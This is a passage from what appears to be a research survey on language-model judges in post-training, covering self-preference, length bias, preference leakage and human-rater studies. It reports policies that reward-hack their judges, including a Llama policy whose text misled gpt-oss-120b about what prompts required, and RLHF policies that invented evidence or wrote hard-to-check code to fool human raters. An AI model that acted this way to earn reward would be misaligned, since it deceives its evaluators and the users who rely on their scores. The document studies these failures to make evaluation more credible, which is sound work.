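Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design with newer models and ran into this problem. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters then learned from about 164,000 examples to predict those scores, and so became judges themselves. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning.

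The researchers then used each judge to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

On a fixed set of answers, judges with and without reasoning had similar agreement with the gold standard. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 85.9 and 89.3.

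Policies trained by the judges without reasoning earned ever higher scores from those judges, in most cases reaching the maximum of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell sharply. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a drift penalty. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge detailed grading criteria written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement to 89.7, but policies still learned to exploit that judge.

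With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, both scores rose together. The gold score improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Judging by these curves alone, reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

The researchers then read the answers. In more than 100 examples, a Llama policy had consistently stopped following the prompt. It wrote text that misled the judge about what the prompt required and how good the answer was, and gpt-oss-120b gave this text high marks. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times, adding rules against this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect the deception.

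The same kind of answer worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The table shows scores for two Llama policies, one trained with a judge that scored single answers and the other with a judge that compared answers in pairs.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
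| Llama 8B, single-answer judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

GPT-4.1 rated both small policies' creative writing above its own. Taken at face value, the scores in the first column mean that an 8-billion-parameter model writes better than the much stronger model that scored it. But the two Qwen policies trained with single-answer judges did not score as highly on this benchmark.

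One explanation is that the reasoning judges picked up the gold standard's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the imitation step, policies again fooled the training judge while their gold scores stayed low. Skipping the step lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement only from 85.9 to 85.1. But GPT-4.1 was fooled too, and none of the judges had imitated it, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. A reasoning judge may also be harder to fool, so that only tricks that work on many models earn a reward. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a model from another developer might not have been fooled as easily.

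A second judge therefore has to be independent of the first, and a stronger judge isn't necessarily independent. Suppose two judges each approve 10% of a starting policy's bad answers, and training then fills the policy's output with bad answers that the first judge approves. The second judge will still reject about 90% of these answers if its errors are unrelated to the first's, but it will approve nearly all of them if it has the same weaknesses. Measuring how often the two judges agree on ordinary answers doesn't show which case applies, because the starting policy almost never produces the kind of bad answers that training does.

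### Students on their judge's leaderboard

A leaderboard can mislead even when a policy does attempt the task. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model over several rounds on a stronger model's preferences. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7% to 33%, which put it above older versions of GPT-4. The paper presents the method as a way to help a model improve even over a strong teacher such as GPT-4. But a GPT-4 model also scores AlpacaEval 2, and it still preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers about twice as often as the small model's.

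*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) rebuilt the method from its published description, with GPT-4o as both teacher and scorer. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama's. GPT-4o therefore rated the smaller model's answers as nearly equal to its own. When open models from the Llama family replaced GPT-4o in rating the training answers, 62% of the gain remained, so most of it didn't require the scorer's own ratings. However, GPT-4o scored the results in both cases, and every result came from a single run. The paper names an independent judge and repeated runs as the next steps.

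How much such a score could be inflated depends on the size of the scorer's biases, which researchers have measured in several ways.

### Self-preference

A judge may write better answers than its rivals, so counting how often it picks its own doesn't measure bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the writer fixed and changing the judge. It used Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models as both writers and judges, and tested whether, for example, Qwen's answers won more often with a Qwen judge than with the other three. The writer and judge from each family were different models, so no judge rated its own answers.

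Judges from all four families favoured related models, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma), with an average of 6.7. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for blind human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. The median gap between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval 2's top ten was 1.09 points, so a bias of this size could easily change a ranking. The naive measure wrongly made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

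Much of judges' preference for text from their own model family may come from familiarity. Judges gave this text about twice the probability per token that they gave other text, and accounting for this difference reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. A policy that learns to write like its judge could benefit in the same way, although Awuni and colleagues tested only finished models.

Precise grading criteria don't remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether answers met requirements that a program could also check. On programming problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers that failed as those of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. An accurate judge can therefore still make most of its mistakes in its own favour. On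 HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. That figure is less certain than the programming results because the reference was a majority vote among five of the 12 models.

Other studies suggest that much apparent self-preference is confusion. A judge that gets a hard question wrong may approve its own wrong answer for the same reason it would approve another model's. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced judges' inferior answers with equally inferior ones from other models and checked whether the judges' votes changed. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it voted for the substitutes. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figures were 22.3% and 11.9 points. Across reproductions of four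 earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) similarly found that models rated their own selections higher than other models' selections, but that this gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

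These corrections matter for understanding why a judge errs, but they are less reassuring about training. If a judge approves a certain kind of wrong answer, a policy that writes such answers earns the reward whether or not the judge would approve the same mistake from other models.

### Length

Longer answers tend to win and are sometimes better, so a judge's preference for length should be compared with that of people who judged the same answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with those of 12 judge models. Ten of the 12 models chose the longer answer more often than people did. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family in nine of the 12 cases where they rated such answers.

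The judges' explanations were little help in spotting such errors, because a judge could give reasons that fully supported its verdict even when people disagreed with it.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of four judge models but not in the fourth, Skywork. The paper warns that overall agreement with people can hide such differences between judges. Leaderboards can adjust for length, as AlpacaEval 2 does, but this doesn't correct for any other stylistic preferences that a policy has learned.

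### Leakage from judge to student

When a judge supplies a model's training data, the model can pick up features that the judge happens to favor. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this inflates scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model learned to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another.

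The leakage score compares a student's win rate as judged by its own teacher with its average win rate across both teachers. If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher picks its own student about 62% of the time. The table gives this conversion for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student.

| How the judge influenced the student | Leakage score | Wins for an equally good student |
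|---|---|---|
| Student imitated the judge's answers | 23.6% | 62% |
| Student imitated a model from the same series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Student imitated a model from another series in the same family | 2.8% | 51% |
| Student learned from the judge's preferences with DPO | 5.2% | 53% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to preference training. When the judge only chose between answers, leakage was less than a quarter as large as when the student imitated the judge's answers. However, this result comes from one pair of judges and one round of DPO. Liu and colleagues trained their policies against judges for hundreds of steps on the policies' own answers, which gave the policies far more opportunity to adapt to the judges' preferences.

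The effect also varied between pairs of judges. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the imitating students showed almost no leakage.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. Judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair, from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges evidently responded to features they couldn't identify when asked.

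Some of these biases work against the policy. When a judge compares the policy's answer with its own, self-preference favours the judge's answer, while length bias and leakage may favour the policy's. A 45% win rate against the judge, scored by the judge itself, could therefore be too high or too low.

### When people are the judges

A reward model that learns from people's choices also learns their weaknesses as judges, so a policy that fools the reward model may fool people as well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers. In a reading task, a policy built from Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a policy built from DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs.

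The researchers trained each reading policy against one of two reward models. The first had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the second from general chat preferences on the website Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two simplest tests on each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five readers and ten programming students then judged whether answers were correct, without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The last column of the table covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

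| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to the discussion of this experiment in *The Policy Cliff* (2025). After training with the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong more often than chance.

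Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained policy's answers, though they hadn't become careless. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. The reading policy had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong choices. The programming policy wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass the raters' own tests even when they were wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the policies became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

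A later examination of the code greatly weakened the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never saw the passages. They scored only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could not check an argument against its source. The software had also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the part the policy saw during training. When they reran the original setup, the policy gave the same choice, A or B, about 98% of the time.

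Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two reading experiments, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% at the end of the original experiment. When they kept the new model but again hid the passages from the reward model and cut them short for the policy, accuracy stayed near chance. But the reward hacking didn't return, so the change of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

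Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limited information was deliberate and realistic, since human judges often can't check everything. That is reasonable to study, but the paper hadn't mentioned the missing passages. A judge without the passage can reward plausibility but has almost no information about which answer is right. The theory of fixed judges implies that training against such a judge should do little to improve accuracy. The reading results therefore don't show that ordinary preference training has this effect when the judge can see the evidence.

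Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the measurements of the human raters, so those results still stand. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they found that the software had cut off about a third of the experiment's prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to check.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between ratings and honesty in a different setting. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the highest satisfaction rating, up 48% from the baseline. On a marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

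### Checks that would make a gain credible

An answer key is the strongest check, provided that it played no part in training or in choosing when to stop. Wen and colleagues used one to find that rising approval didn't mean rising accuracy. Open-ended tasks have no complete key, but some of their requirements can still be checked. A program that only tests whether an answer has the requested length or format can catch many answers that don't attempt the task, and so can reading a sample of the answers, as Liu and colleagues did.

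For everything else, the best available measure is the judgment of people who know the subject, have time to check and don't know which model wrote what. Time to check matters a great deal. Wen and colleagues' time-limited readers were wrong over 40% of the time even before the policy was trained, judged against an answer key from groups of three to five readers with no time limit. Experts can also disagree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two graduate-level researchers gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs, so a few raters may not be enough to measure a small difference between two models.

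Language models unrelated to the training judge can make larger comparisons affordable. At a minimum, they should come from other developers and have supplied no answers, preferences or reasoning for the training. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three models from different developers as gold-standard judges to separate a judge's self-preference from real differences in quality. The paper acknowledges that stronger judges might give more accurate results.

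A panel is not automatically independent. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, panels didn't outperform the best single judge. Comparing a panel's verdicts with human verdicts on the trained policy's answers helps, because agreement on older answers wouldn't have revealed the failure of gpt-oss-120b.

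Showing that the trained policy writes better than its judge also requires answers from the judge and the starting policy. All three should get the same instructions and number of attempts, and someone other than the judge should compare their answers.

The comparison must also include enough prompts. If ties are impossible and the two models are equally good, chance alone will often give one of them up to 60% of the wins on 100 prompts, or up to about 53.5% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts. Adding prompts reduces the effect of chance but not the family bias that Awuni and colleagues measured, which could push a model's win rate above 53.5% on any number of prompts.

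Few experiments pass all of these checks. The Norwegian study comes close because native speakers compared the policy's answers directly with the judge's. But they rated only fluency, which the judge had not rewarded.
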